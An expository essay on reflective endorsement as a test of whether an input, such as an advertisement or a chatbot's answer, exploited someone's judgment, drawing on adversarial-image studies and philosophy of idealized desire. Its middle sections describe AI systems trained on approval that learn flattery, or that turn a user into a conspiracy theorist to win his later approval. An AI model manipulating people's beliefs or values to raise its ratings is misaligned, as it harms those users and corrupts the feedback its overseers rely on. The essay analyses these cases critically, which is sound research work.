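# Reflective endorsement as the test of whether human judgment has been exploited

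## Why exploited judgments are hard to define without a known right answer

Reflective endorsement is a person's continued acceptance of a judgment, or of the way they reached it, after suitable reflection. "Suitable" usually means some mix of more time, more information, a calmer state of mind and better reasoning. Philosophers have used versions of the idea to define what is good for a person. Some AI safety researchers use it more narrowly, to define when something has exploited a person's judgment. On this proposal, an exploit is an input, such as an advertisement, a speech or a chatbot's answer, that produces a judgment the person would reject after suitable reflection.

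Many things change people's minds, and most of them are harmless or good, such as a friend's advice, a news report or a sound argument. The bad influences are fairly easy to pick out when there is a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on the person judging. A shopper who leaves a store believing that 30 percent off 80 dollars comes to 40 dollars has made a mistake, however pleased she is, and the sign that misled her was probably a bad influence. A voter deciding how harshly to punish burglars has no ground truth to check against, so bad influences on that judgment are harder to identify.

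The notion of an exploit comes from machine learning, where ground truth seemed at first to be no trouble at all.

### Adversarial examples and the meaning of "error"

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The standard examples are images. An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and assigns a probability to each category on a fixed list. An attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly, say as "cat", and chooses a wrong label, say "dog". The attacker then computes which slight change to each pixel would raise the probability of "dog", makes those changes, and repeats. If X is the original picture, X′ the altered one and y the wrong label, the attacker looks for the X′ that minimizes −log P(y | X′) without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε. In one well-known case, an invisible change of less than 1/255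 of the brightness range changed a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

Whether a judgment has been exploited depends on what counts as an error. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as one that causes a mistake, which they distinguish from a departure from human judgment. If departing from human judgment were the definition, nobody could ever make an adversarial example for a human. The distinction is easy to keep for some tasks. For example, a hurried person's guess has no bearing on whether a number is prime. It is harder to keep for a doctored photograph, which no longer shows a real scene that someone could go back and check. Elsayed and colleagues settled this by convention. They took the label that people had given the original picture as the right answer for the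 altered one, and assumed that the alteration was too small to change what the picture showed.

### The same attack on human viewers

The usual attack needs access to the classifier's internals, which nobody has for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues therefore built their images against ten classifiers at once, added to each a layer that imitates the blur of the human retina, and tested whether the effect carried over to people. Thirty-eight participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of high-contrast noise that cut visual processing short. They then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. As a control, the experimenters flipped the same alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its strength the same but broke its alignment with the picture.

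People made more mistakes on the aligned version. The 2018 paper gives the average effect only in charts, but Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an error rate between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than the control for what appears to be the same group of participants. In another condition, neither label was correct. A participant might see an airplane and have to call it a cat or a dog. The alteration still pushed choices toward the label the attacker had picked.

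To viewers with no time limit, the altered pictures generally still looked like what they had originally shown. Even in the airplane condition, the bias was clear among fast answers and statistically undetectable among slow ones. It makes sense to say these viewers were fooled, because they would take back their answers after a proper look. But this treats human judgment with more time as the ground truth. Elsayed and colleagues noted that anyone hoping to fool people who have no time limit would need a better source of truth than human labels.

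Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, leaving two nearly identical versions of one picture on the screen until participants chose between them. The alterations were much smaller than in 2018, between 2 and 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. In one of the three main experiments, each with about 390 participants, people might be asked which of two pictures of an omelet looked more like a cat. Participants chose the version that the classifiers favored more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. With the faintest alteration in the omelet-style experiment, people picked the predicted image 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a neural network that had played no part in making the images. The human effect was small, but it appeared in every category tested.

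In the omelet experiment, neither omelet was a cat, so neither choice was wrong. When the experimenters simply asked what a single altered picture showed, participants made few errors. The experiment could measure influence by comparing participants' choices with random choice, but calling that influence an error would also have required a right answer. The lack of a right answer is a much bigger problem for judgments of value.

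Both studies are by now history. In August 2023, the same month in which Veerabadran and colleagues published theirs, another team reported far larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used classifiers that had already been hardened by training on adversarial images. Their participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Random noise of the size they allowed barely affects people, raising the error rate from 11.6 to 13.4 percent. Alterations of the same size that a hardened classifier had guided moved about 90 percent of reports away from the original animal. When the experimenters aimed at a particular other animal, people named it 60 percent of the time, against about 11 percent by chance. A longer look did not help, either. The supplementary material, under the title *Strong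 and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, shows the effect holding steady up to 800 milliseconds. (That is still a glance, and says little about what a minute would do.)

Results this strong make the 2018 convention harder to defend. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error when it differs from the label of the unaltered picture. But if nine people in ten report a different animal, and still do when given longer to look, one could just as well say that the picture now shows a different animal. Researchers who test classifiers have the same problem. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), common attacks produce images that fool people too, so the label a human would give no longer matches the label used to score the classifier.

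People and classifiers do not appear to share all their weaknesses. In 2020, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reported that their agreement on adversarial images was weak, and that it fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of hardened classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to label them without a time limit. On images built to make a given classifier disagree with another, that classifier predicted an individual's choice about half the time, which is chance. The majority view of other participants predicted it 85 to 87 percent of the time. The images were generated without an original to check against, so agreement among people was the only standard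 available.

### Why none of these standards carries over to values

Vision researchers have thus had several substitutes for a real object: the label from before the alteration, the majority view, and the verdict after a longer look. Suppose a woman watches a campaign video about a burglary victim and comes away in favor of mandatory prison terms. Every statement in the video is true. Did the video exploit her judgment?

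Her opinion from before the video is a poor standard, because every change of mind would then be an error, even one caused by a good argument. We also can't assume that a small change to the input leaves the right answer unchanged, as we can with small changes to an image's pixels. Adding the four words "the man was innocent" to an account of a trial should reverse the reader's verdict.

Majority opinion cannot settle which value judgments are right, because being outvoted does not show that a person has made a mistake. If it did, the early opponents of slavery would have had faulty judgment. Experts can say how longer prison sentences affect the burglary rate, but they have no special authority on how many years of a stranger's life a lower rate is worth.

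AI safety researchers have debated this problem by asking whether human values have adversarial examples. An image classifier does well on pictures like those in its training data but can behave arbitrarily on others. The worry is that human values may likewise make sense only in a small range of situations, roughly those that resemble the circumstances in which people acquired them, and lead to bad behavior outside that range. Situations outside it might include entertainment more addictive than anything now on sale, sudden and enormous power, or a moral argument that is wrong but almost impossible to resist. On this view, if people's reactions to such situations are close to random, it would be a mistake to treat those reactions as what people really value and then maximize it.

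One rather good objection is that a value system looks like its own ground truth, whereas a classifier that labels a panda a gibbon can be checked against the actual animal. If someone in a strange new situation prefers A to B, then by that person's values A is better, and calling the preference wrong seems to require either an objective morality or somebody else's values. The objector can add that much of what looks like a shift in values is really a shift in belief, which is surely true of many cases. The woman who watched the video may have come to think that burglars reoffend more often than they do, and statistics can show that she is mistaken. But this doesn't cover the case in which she has every relevant fact right and still weighs prison differently while the victim's face is fresh in her mind.

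The reply is that people do not treat all of their own reactions as equally authoritative. They regret purchases, and they are ashamed of things they said in anger. They give more authority to a value that grew out of long experience, or that they have reasons for, than to one that a cosmic ray might have caused by striking their brains. Their reactions can therefore be compared with the verdict they would reach in an improved situation whose authority they accept. Philosophers call such an improvement an idealization. Some inputs lead people to judge badly by the standard of an idealization they themselves endorse, and we can say this without relying on an outside morality. The formal test of reflective endorsement develops this reply in detail.

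People can be vulnerable even to bad inputs they are able to recognize, because they may recognize them too late. A person can see through a sales pitch next week and still have signed the contract tonight. This is a reply to a further objection, that bad inputs are either impossible for anyone to recognize, and so hopeless to deal with, or recognizable, and so never a real threat. Deliberate reasoning does catch many mistaken first impressions, and that may be enough protection against other people most of the time. It is much less clear whether it would protect against something that had searched specifically for arguments able to get past it. The reply works only if the later judgment is more reliable than the earlier one, and results on that differ even in the vision experiments: a longer look undid most of the effect in 2018 and almost none of it, up to 800 milliseconds, in 2023.

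### Training on human approval

The missing definition matters in practice because developers train AI systems on human approval. In the common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and training adjusts the AI system so that its answers score higher on the prediction. This process searches for outputs that people rate well, much as the attack on a classifier searches for pixels that raise a probability. If some answers win high ratings for bad reasons, such as flattery, the search can find them without anyone intending it. Developers can check a computer program or a proof and discover that the raters were wrong, but they have no such check for advice about whether to leave a marriage. The lack of a definition also gives an advantage to anyone who manipulates people on purpose. A manipulator can easily measure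 whether the target was persuaded, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, which requires the missing definition.

At least one developer has already written a version of the test into its instructions for an AI system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to avoid flattering people, and to avoid fostering dependence on itself where this is not in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and can rely on Claude for it, but the case changes if they have said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the document asks Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about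 the person having other good sources of support.

The test depends on what a person would endorse on reflection. Claude will seldom be around for that reflection, so it has to guess the verdict from what the person has said and what it can reasonably infer about their interests. The passage doesn't specify how long the imagined reflection lasts or what the person learns during it. To keep Claude from imposing its own idea of a good life, Askell and colleagues point it to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, according to which flattery and manipulation are corrosive and moralizing is disrespectful.

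## How the reflective endorsement test works

The test takes a person P, an input x, the effect e that x had on P's judgment, and an idealization I of P's situation. It returns a verdict V(P, x, e, I) of "endorse", "reject" or "no stable answer". The input x exploited P's judgment if V = "reject".

In the example of the campaign video about a burglary victim, P is the woman who watched it, x is the video, and e is her change from opposing mandatory prison terms to favoring them. For I, we might imagine giving her a month, the figures on reoffending, and a few long conversations with people who disagree with her. The video exploited her judgment if she would then take her new opinion back, and merely persuaded her if she would keep it.

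So whether an input is an exploit depends on the person it affects. The same video can exploit her judgment but not her neighbor's, if the neighbor would keep the opinion after the same month. The verdict can also change with I, and philosophers disagree about how much information I should contain. Anyone who calls an input an exploit should therefore describe the reflection they have in mind.

The test includes the third verdict because many people have no settled opinion about prison terms. The woman's reflection might end differently depending on whether she read the statistics before or after the conversations. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which questions what the human ratings used in AI training measure, distinguishes cases that are easy to confuse. A rater who picks answer A over answer B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference. But a rater's choices may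 also vary because there is no underlying preference, or because they depend on the wording and order of presentation.

To find out which of these describes the woman, we would have to imagine her reflecting many times, with changes in order and wording that shouldn't matter. If nearly all of these reflections end the same way, the verdict is "endorse" or "reject". If they split, there is no stable answer, and the test doesn't settle whether the video was an exploit. This may be the result for a fair number of political opinions.

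Most other accounts of manipulation focus more on the influencer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) surveys notions based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, among which researchers had reached no consensus. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, hiding the influencer's intentions or using emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get around careful scrutiny. Under the endorsement test, the influencer doesn't matter, so a recommendation algorithm can exploit people's judgment even if nobody meant it to, and we don't have to settle whether an AI system has intentions. The drawback is that a lie may not count as exploitation if the victim would be content with the opinion it produced.

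### What exactly the person endorses

Suppose a man quits smoking because his sister tells him a scan found a shadow on his lung. Two years later he learns she made it up. He is glad he quit but furious about the lie.

He can endorse the judgment that he should not smoke and the act of quitting, as he does, while rejecting the way his sister brought them about. Since the definition of an exploit concerns the judgment, which he endorses, the lie did not exploit his judgment about smoking. It did exploit a different judgment, his belief that he had a shadow on his lung. A doctor could have corrected that belief without the endorsement test, because it has a ground truth.

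The definition has more trouble with the opposite case, in which a person rejects a judgment but has no complaint about how she reached it. A surgeon honestly recommends an operation on the best evidence available, the patient agrees, and a large trial later shows that the operation is useless. If the idealization includes the later trial, the surgeon's advice counts as an exploit, which is absurd. The definition could limit the idealization to what people could have known at the time, or require that the person reject both the judgment and the method. But under the second fix, no influence counts as an exploit if the person doesn't mind its method, however bad the resulting judgment.

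Acts are the least reliable guide of the three because their results depend on luck. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for ways that chatbots disempower their users in real conversations, does not count a user's regret as evidence that the chatbot distorted their values if they regret the act only because it turned out badly. It also counts a changed opinion as genuine moral learning if the user has thought the chatbot's view through and feels that the new opinion authentically represents their values. This is a sensible way to read a transcript, but a thorough manipulation could leave its victim with the same feeling.

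### Continuation, review and two-path comparison

The phrase "after suitable reflection" doesn't specify who reflects. It could be the woman who has seen the video or the woman as she was that morning, and the two may well disagree. There are three versions of the test.

In the continuation version, P sees x, reflects under I, and then gives a verdict. This version is the easiest to imitate in practice, because we can go back to a real person a month later and ask. Its weakness is that x may have changed the values P uses to judge x.

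Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a simple mathematical model of this weakness in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores each exposure at −100, but once converted he scores it at +100. θ stands for everything in Bob's mind that affects his evaluations, with θ₀ at the start and θ_H at the end, and R_θ(t) is the score that Bob in state θ gives to what happens at step t. A system that maximizes the final Bob's approval, Σ R_θH(t), will convert him even if it can act for only one step, because the sum leaves out the scores he would give in state θ₀. The final Bob has not reflected, so he is not quite the judge that the continuation version requires, but adding reflection would help only if it undid the conversion.

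In the review version, P as they were before exposure learns what x is and what it would do to them, without undergoing it, and then accepts or rejects the influence. In the model, this corresponds roughly to maximizing Σ R_θ0(t), the approval of the initial Bob, who would refuse the conspiracy theories. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, similarly suggests that the people who evaluate a possible future should not be the people living in it, so that an AI system can't improve its grade by manipulating the inhabitants. Making them content might otherwise be easier for the system than serving them well.

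Review by a person's earlier self can fail because the earlier self may be the one who needs to change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a client's initial preferences. If the client begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Similarly, the smoker's wish to keep smoking was partly caused by nicotine, so it is not obvious why his judgment before the lie should be decisive.

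In a two-path comparison, we ask what P would conclude after reflecting with exposure to x and what P would conclude after reflecting without it, and we give neither conclusion priority. If P reaches the same judgment on both paths, that judgment becomes the standard against which we can compare P's immediate reaction to x. If the judgments differ, x had an effect that reflection did not remove. Comparing only two paths can't show which of them went wrong, so I will treat disagreement as "no stable answer".

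Adding more paths can break the tie, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* contains an example. A brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips picks a ten-second ad to show you. Five years later, after much thought, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them. You can find nothing wrong with your reasoning, so the ad passes the continuation test. But you could have seen many other ads, and beforehand you had no strong preference among them. Nearly all the versions of you who saw a different ad think the paperclip project is a bad idea. This makes your conclusion suspect, even if nobody can explain how the ad worked.

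Predicting what all those other versions would think is hard. The hope in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is that an AI system as capable as the marketer's could do it, since the marketer had to make similar predictions to choose the ad. The comparison can also go wrong when the conditions humans are adapted to are rare among the situations compared. Suppose that most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad without their noticing, and that ordinary air would not. If we compared people across many atmospheres, most of them would be mad, and the test would favor their judgment over that of the sane minority. The suggested remedy is to presume in favor of the average outcome unless there is evidence that a particular situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to.

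Some proposals combine versions of the test. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would allow an AI system to act only if it meets several constraints. One, which they call reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied people may be with what happened, judged by their final preferences. This is close to continuation. Another limits how far the system may move people's preferences from where a baseline would have taken them. If π is the system's policy and π₀ the baseline, the distance d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) must stay below a cap at every step t, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget. This resembles two-path comparison without the reflection. Bob's conversion could satisfy the first constraint, but a low enough cap on the distance would rule it out.

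The cap restricts large improvements as much as large corruptions, though, and somebody has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is not good enough where people's preferences already reflect something like addiction.

### A sale, a novel and a machine

The versions agree about ordinary sales tricks. A salesman falsely tells a customer that the price of a fitted kitchen goes up at midnight, and she signs for 9,000 dollars without looking anywhere else. A week later she finds out that there was no deadline and that a shop nearby sells a similar kitchen for 6,000. She rejects her decision, so the sale fails the continuation test. If someone had described the trick to her on the morning of the sale, she would have rejected it then too. And if she had never heard of a deadline,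 she would have compared prices and reached the same conclusion she reaches now, that the kitchen was not worth 9,000 dollars.

Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If she read it and then reflected for a year, she would still be an egoist, and she would say the book had shown her a more compelling way to live. The continuation verdict is "endorse". Today the prospect dismays her. If it still dismays her after further reflection, she remains an altruist and the review verdict is "reject".

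Hardly any other novels would make her an egoist, which is some evidence that this one manipulated her, but I don't think it's conclusive. The same reasoning would cast suspicion on the only pamphlet that turns readers against slavery in a town where everyone owns slaves. An unusual result is better evidence of manipulation if somebody chose the input for its effect, as the marketer did, than if the reader came across it by chance.

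We can't always give both paths the same information without also giving both the exposure we are testing. With the kitchen this is easy, because we can tell the customer the true prices without the sales pitch. But a summary of a novel leaves out much of what makes it persuasive. If the second path includes reading the whole book, both paths include the exposure and there is nothing left to compare, except perhaps the order in which the reader read things.

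The third case adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. His experience machine, as Kraut (2024) describes it, gives a detached brain any illusory experience that the subject chooses. Suppose that people who spend time in such a machine, tuned for bliss, regularly come to regard that time as the highest good. The machine sends their brains very strong reward signals of the same kind that travel, good food or love produce. Users who reflect on their new view endorse it. A person who now cares more about friendship and achievement than about pleasure would probably reject the influence in advance, but she has never felt what she is rejecting, and no description can make up for that. Her review verdict therefore deserves less weight here than it did for the novel. The continuation verdict is also problematic, because it might depend on whether users reflect inside the machine,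 just after leaving it, or after a year without it.

| Case | Continuation | Review | Two-path comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen sold under a false deadline | Reject | Reject | Reject: both paths go against the sale |
| Novel that turns altruists into egoists | Endorse | Reject | No stable answer: the paths disagree |
| Machine whose users come to prize it | Endorse | Reject, but without knowing the experience | No stable answer: the paths disagree |

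The false deadline changed what the customer believed but not her standards, so she could still use them to judge the sale. The novel and the machine change the standards themselves, so it matters a great deal whose standards we use. Some process of reflection will approve almost any change of values, including one it produced itself, so this sort of influence can easily pass the continuation test.

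There may be no formal way to choose between the versions. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's case also fits a different story in which the influence looks desirable. They compared eight objectives for an AI system whose users' preferences change, including approval by the final self, by the initial self, and by the self that would have developed without the system. Each objective either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action under it was to do nothing. I think review and two-path comparison are better suited to catching exploits of values, and continuation is adequate for exploits that work through false beliefs.

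### Real reflection as evidence

The definition of an exploit so far relies on ideal reflection, which nobody can carry out. We can observe actual reflection, such as when a customer sleeps on a decision or a voter talks it over with her brother, but it is only evidence of what ideal reflection would conclude. Economists use it as evidence when they treat a revised choice as a sign that the original was wrong. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people revise choices, cites Breig and Feldman (2024), who studied choices that people changed without receiving new information and interpreted the original choices as mistakes. That is a reasonable guess, but sometimes the original choice was right and the revision is the mistake.

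The evidence can mislead in either direction. A false pass is an exploit that the person still endorses after actual reflection, as could happen with the kitchen if the customer never finds out about the deadline. A false alarm is a legitimate influence that the person rejects after actual reflection. For example, a patient might accept a doctor's good advice, then think about it for a week and talk himself out of it because he is frightened.

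Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 influences act on people's judgments and 100 of them are exploits. Actual reflection overturns 60 percent of the exploits and 10 percent of the other 900 influences. People then correctly reject 60 exploits but miss 40, which are false passes. They also reject 90 legitimate influences, which are false alarms. Only 40 percent of the 150 influences they reject are exploits.

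Rejection is still informative, since it raises the chance that an influence was an exploit from 10 percent to 40 percent. But treating every later rejection as proof of an exploit would be wrong 60 percent of the time. Among the 850 influences that survive reflection, 40 are exploits, a little under 5 percent.

In general, let b be the share of influences that are exploits, c the share of exploits that reflection overturns, and f the share of legitimate influences that it overturns. The share of rejected influences that are exploits is then

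bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

If f falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, there are 18 false alarms instead of 90, and 77 percent of rejected influences are exploits. Improving c raises that share much less. With f still at 10 percent, the share would reach only 53 percent even if reflection overturned every exploit, because legitimate influences outnumber exploits nine to one and a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. But c matters more to someone who wants to know whether a surviving judgment is safe to act on, since it determines the number of false passes.

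These counts also depend on which version of the test defines exploitation. If the reader of the novel is still an egoist after years of real thought, she is a false pass under the review version, but under the continuation version she was probably never exploited.

The rates would also change once people had a reason to change them. A marketer who tries a thousand sales pitches and keeps the ones that lead to few cancellations will end up with good offers and false passes. To measure c and f, researchers also need to know which influences are exploits. They can know this when they plant a false claim themselves, and then count how often people abandon it after thinking it over. For judgments of value, they would have to assume that the same rates apply.

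## Full information and the ideal advisor

The endorsement test can't be applied until someone specifies I, the idealization. Philosophers proposed many idealizations long before anyone worried about exploits, mostly to define what is good for a person. Most of these proposals are subjectivist, meaning they hold that something is good for you because you have the right kind of favorable attitude toward it. But your actual desires are a poor standard. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, so getting what she wants would do her no good. Subjectivists have therefore mostly looked to what people would want if they knew more, could imagine their options better or reasoned without mistakes.

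### What each account adds

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick added foresight. In *The Methods of Ethics* he wrote that if we explain "good" in terms of desire at all, we must mean what a person would desire with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of how things would turn out. The emotional forecast is hard to make. A couple deciding whether to have a child can look up how much sleep new parents lose without learning what it is like to be that tired. Even with a perfect forecast, the person still judges by what she cares about now, but she knows her options much better.

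Roderick Firth's ideal observer, described in 1952, knows all the nonmoral facts and can imagine them vividly. It has no stake in the outcome and no special attachment to anyone, it is consistent, and it is otherwise a normal human being. It is not an improved version of any particular person. Firth used it to explain moral statements, so that calling an act right means, roughly, that such an observer would approve of it. Everyone then gets the same verdict on mandatory prison terms. This makes the observer a poor choice for detecting exploits, because the woman who watched the campaign video about a burglary victim could disagree with it even if nobody had ever tried to influence her.

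Richard Brandt's 1979 proposal, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, is closer to something a person could do. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they might affect the desire in question. Nobody may praise, scold or reward her during the process, because only the facts should influence the desire. For example, a man who has feared dogs since one bit him at the age of four would repeatedly picture how most dogs behave. Brandt would call his fear rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades.

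The verdict is the one the man gives after the procedure, as in the continuation version of the test. Brandt accepted the awkward consequence that a desire counts as rational if someone instilled it so early and so firmly that facts no longer affect it. Desires that a manipulator instilled in small children could therefore pass Brandt's test.

In 1986 Peter Railton proposed judging a person's good by what a fully informed version of her would want her actual, uninformed self to want, rather than by what the informed version would want for herself. The two can differ because information changes a person's needs. A hiker lost in the woods badly needs a map, but a fully informed version of her would already know the way and have no use for one. On Railton's account, the informed version is an ideal advisor, who judges on behalf of the actual person and allows for that person's ignorance and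 weaknesses. In Railton's own example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, whether or not he wanted any himself.

Railton's question can give the wrong answer when we are looking for exploits. One example is the man who quit smoking because his sister falsely told him that a scan had found a shadow on his lung. A fully informed version of him knows there is no shadow. But if we ask this version what he wants his actual self to believe, he may well choose the lie, because it keeps him off cigarettes. To detect exploits of belief, we are safer asking the informed version whether he accepts the judgment himself, and using Railton's question only for judgments about what the actual person should do.

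In David Lewis's 1989 account, a person needs accurate powers of imagination but, as Sobel points out, does not need to know every true fact. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a thoughtful addict can desire a drug without valuing it. Something is a value for people like us if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as we can. On this account, the woman who watched the video would have to imagine a prisoner's ninth year in a cell as vividly as the video made her imagine the burglary, and doing so might change her mind even if she learned no new statistics.

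In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed an aim for powerful AI systems that he hoped a machine could at least approximate. Telling such a system to do what is good gives it nothing to compute, like telling a chess program to make moves it won't later regret. He called his alternative coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It is a collective verdict, and covers only matters on which people's extrapolated wishes agree.

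In the simplest step of the extrapolation, an AI system models how a man makes decisions and predicts that he will drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. The system replaces his belief in the model with its own better information, leaves his wants unchanged and runs the model again. It now predicts that he will leave the glass alone. This works only if his wants can be cleanly separated from his beliefs, and the later steps are much less mechanical. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as they heard the missing fact, while at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

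### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Most critics of these accounts were attacking a complete theory of a person's good, one that could rank any two lives she might lead. The endorsement test only compares two judgments on one question, such as whether burglars should get mandatory prison terms, so some of the objections matter much less for it.

David Velleman's objection to Brandt, from 1988, matters about as much for both. It runs as follows:

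1. On Brandt's account, what is good for a person depends on what she would want after a vivid presentation of the relevant facts.
2. The same facts allow many presentations, all accurate and equally complete, and people's desires respond differently to different ones.
3. The facts do not determine which presentation is the right one.
4. So there is often no single answer to what she would want, unless we choose a presentation on other grounds.

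Some differences in presentation are harmless. If a surgeon says that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, a careful patient can work out that 10 die. But there is no such conversion between a table of reoffending rates, the story of one burglary victim and the story of one prisoner's children. The woman could study all three, but she would still see them in some order and with some emphasis, and anyone who wanted to steer her could use that.

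The campaign video was a vivid presentation of true facts. If the idealization requires vividness, the video's makers can argue that watching it was part of the reflection rather than the influence being tested. The best response is probably to vary the presentation, as with order and wording, and to accept "no stable answer" if the verdicts differ. That result is a problem for a theory meant to identify what is good for people, but not for the endorsement test.

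Sobel defended idealization in 2009, but in 1994 he had raised one of the hardest problems for it. An advisor can rank two lives only if she knows what each would be like to live. She must somehow experience both, because a person with one set of values and experiences may be unable to grasp from a description what a very different life is like. But living one life may change what it is like to live the other.

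He considered two ways around this. In the serial model, the advisor lives one life after another and remembers them all. But she can't know all her possible first kisses this way, because after the first few lives she remembers having kissed someone. In the amnesia model, she forgets each life before starting the next, so each first kiss still feels like one, and she gets all the memories back at the end. But then a single person must take in an enormous number of lives, some led by people who would have despised each other. If she remembers being both a nun and a gambler, she can rank the two lives by the nun's standards, the gambler's, her original ones, or whatever standards she has after the shock of remembering. Nothing in the model singles out one of these as correct.

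One proposal tries to avoid the problem by replacing the advisor with a parliament of many simulated versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. None of them would need to remember more than one life. However, there is no agreed way to combine the votes of different people, and it isn't obvious why combining the votes of different versions of one person should be easier.

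Sobel also worried that an advisor who had known the best possible lives might see the actual person's life as most people see severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. This objection seems less serious. An advisor with a perfect forecast would also know how the life feels to the person living it, and that person has not lost anything. The advisor would be mistaken to feel the difference as a loss, and a better-designed idealization could remove that mistake.

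Don Loeb published a further critique in 1995. Sobel later wrote that he, Velleman, Loeb and Connie Rosati had all assumed that full information accounts are in trouble if no one could have a perfect forecast of every available option.

The endorsement test seldom needs such forecasts. The customer who bought a fitted kitchen under a false deadline only has to imagine another kitchen that costs 3,000 dollars less. The woman with the video only has to think about a policy, which she can do without having lived as a burglar, a victim and a judge. The problem returns when an input changes which lives a person can appreciate. To judge the novel that turns altruists into egoists, a reader would have to know what each way of life is like for someone who lives it, and then compare the two from a standpoint that is neither altruistic nor egoistic.

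### Whether the advisor is still the same person

Suppose that a fully informed advisor is possible. Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why anybody should listen to hers. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, separates two lines of argument. One concerns alienation from the advisor:

1. A person's good must connect with what she cares about.
2. To appreciate all her options, the advisor needs emotional capacities that the person herself may lack.
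3. An advisor with those capacities may care about things that leave the person cold.
4. So what the advisor wants for her may have no connection with anything she cares about, in which case it isn't her good.

Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. The advisor must feel for the friends to understand how much this hurts them. If the person has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may matter no more to her than a chocolate lover's choice of dessert matters to someone who hates chocolate.

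Rosati also argues that the advisor is not a coherent character. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes either way, but someone deciding whether to become kind and attentive or stubbornly insensitive is choosing which sensibilities to have. It takes a particular sort of person to fully appreciate each life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

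Norlin was not fully convinced, because he thought Rosati had shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also pointed out that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the resulting account. She herself wrote of "ordinary optimal conditions" in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

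Rosati also objected that full information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answered that such ideals can count among her motivations. This would help with some cases of alienation. The blunt friend may lack empathy but still wish she were kinder. If so, a more empathetic advisor is closer to the person she wants to be.

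Alienation is a real problem for the endorsement test, because an exploit should be bad by the person's own standards. If a callous man laughs at a cruel joke about a colleague, a version of him with far more empathy would be ashamed of laughing. It would be odd to conclude that the joke exploited his judgment, since he had no standard that it bypassed. The idealization should therefore add things the actual person already considers improvements, such as correct prices or a night's sleep, and mostly leave their emotional capacities alone. The incoherence argument is less worrying here, because few exploits require a choice between two personalities.

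A fully informed version of a person would also differ from that person much more than the phrase suggests. To hold full information, a man named Joe would need far more memory than any human has, and many concepts that no human has. In one thought experiment the result is "galaxy Joe", a mind that grew out of Joe's and runs on a brain the size of a galaxy. The world galaxy Joe would most like to create is full of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors in intricate patterns. He shows it to Joe but can't explain what is good about it in terms Joe would understand. He suggests that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He tells Joe that using the same resources to make a meadow full of happy puppies would be a dreadful mistake.

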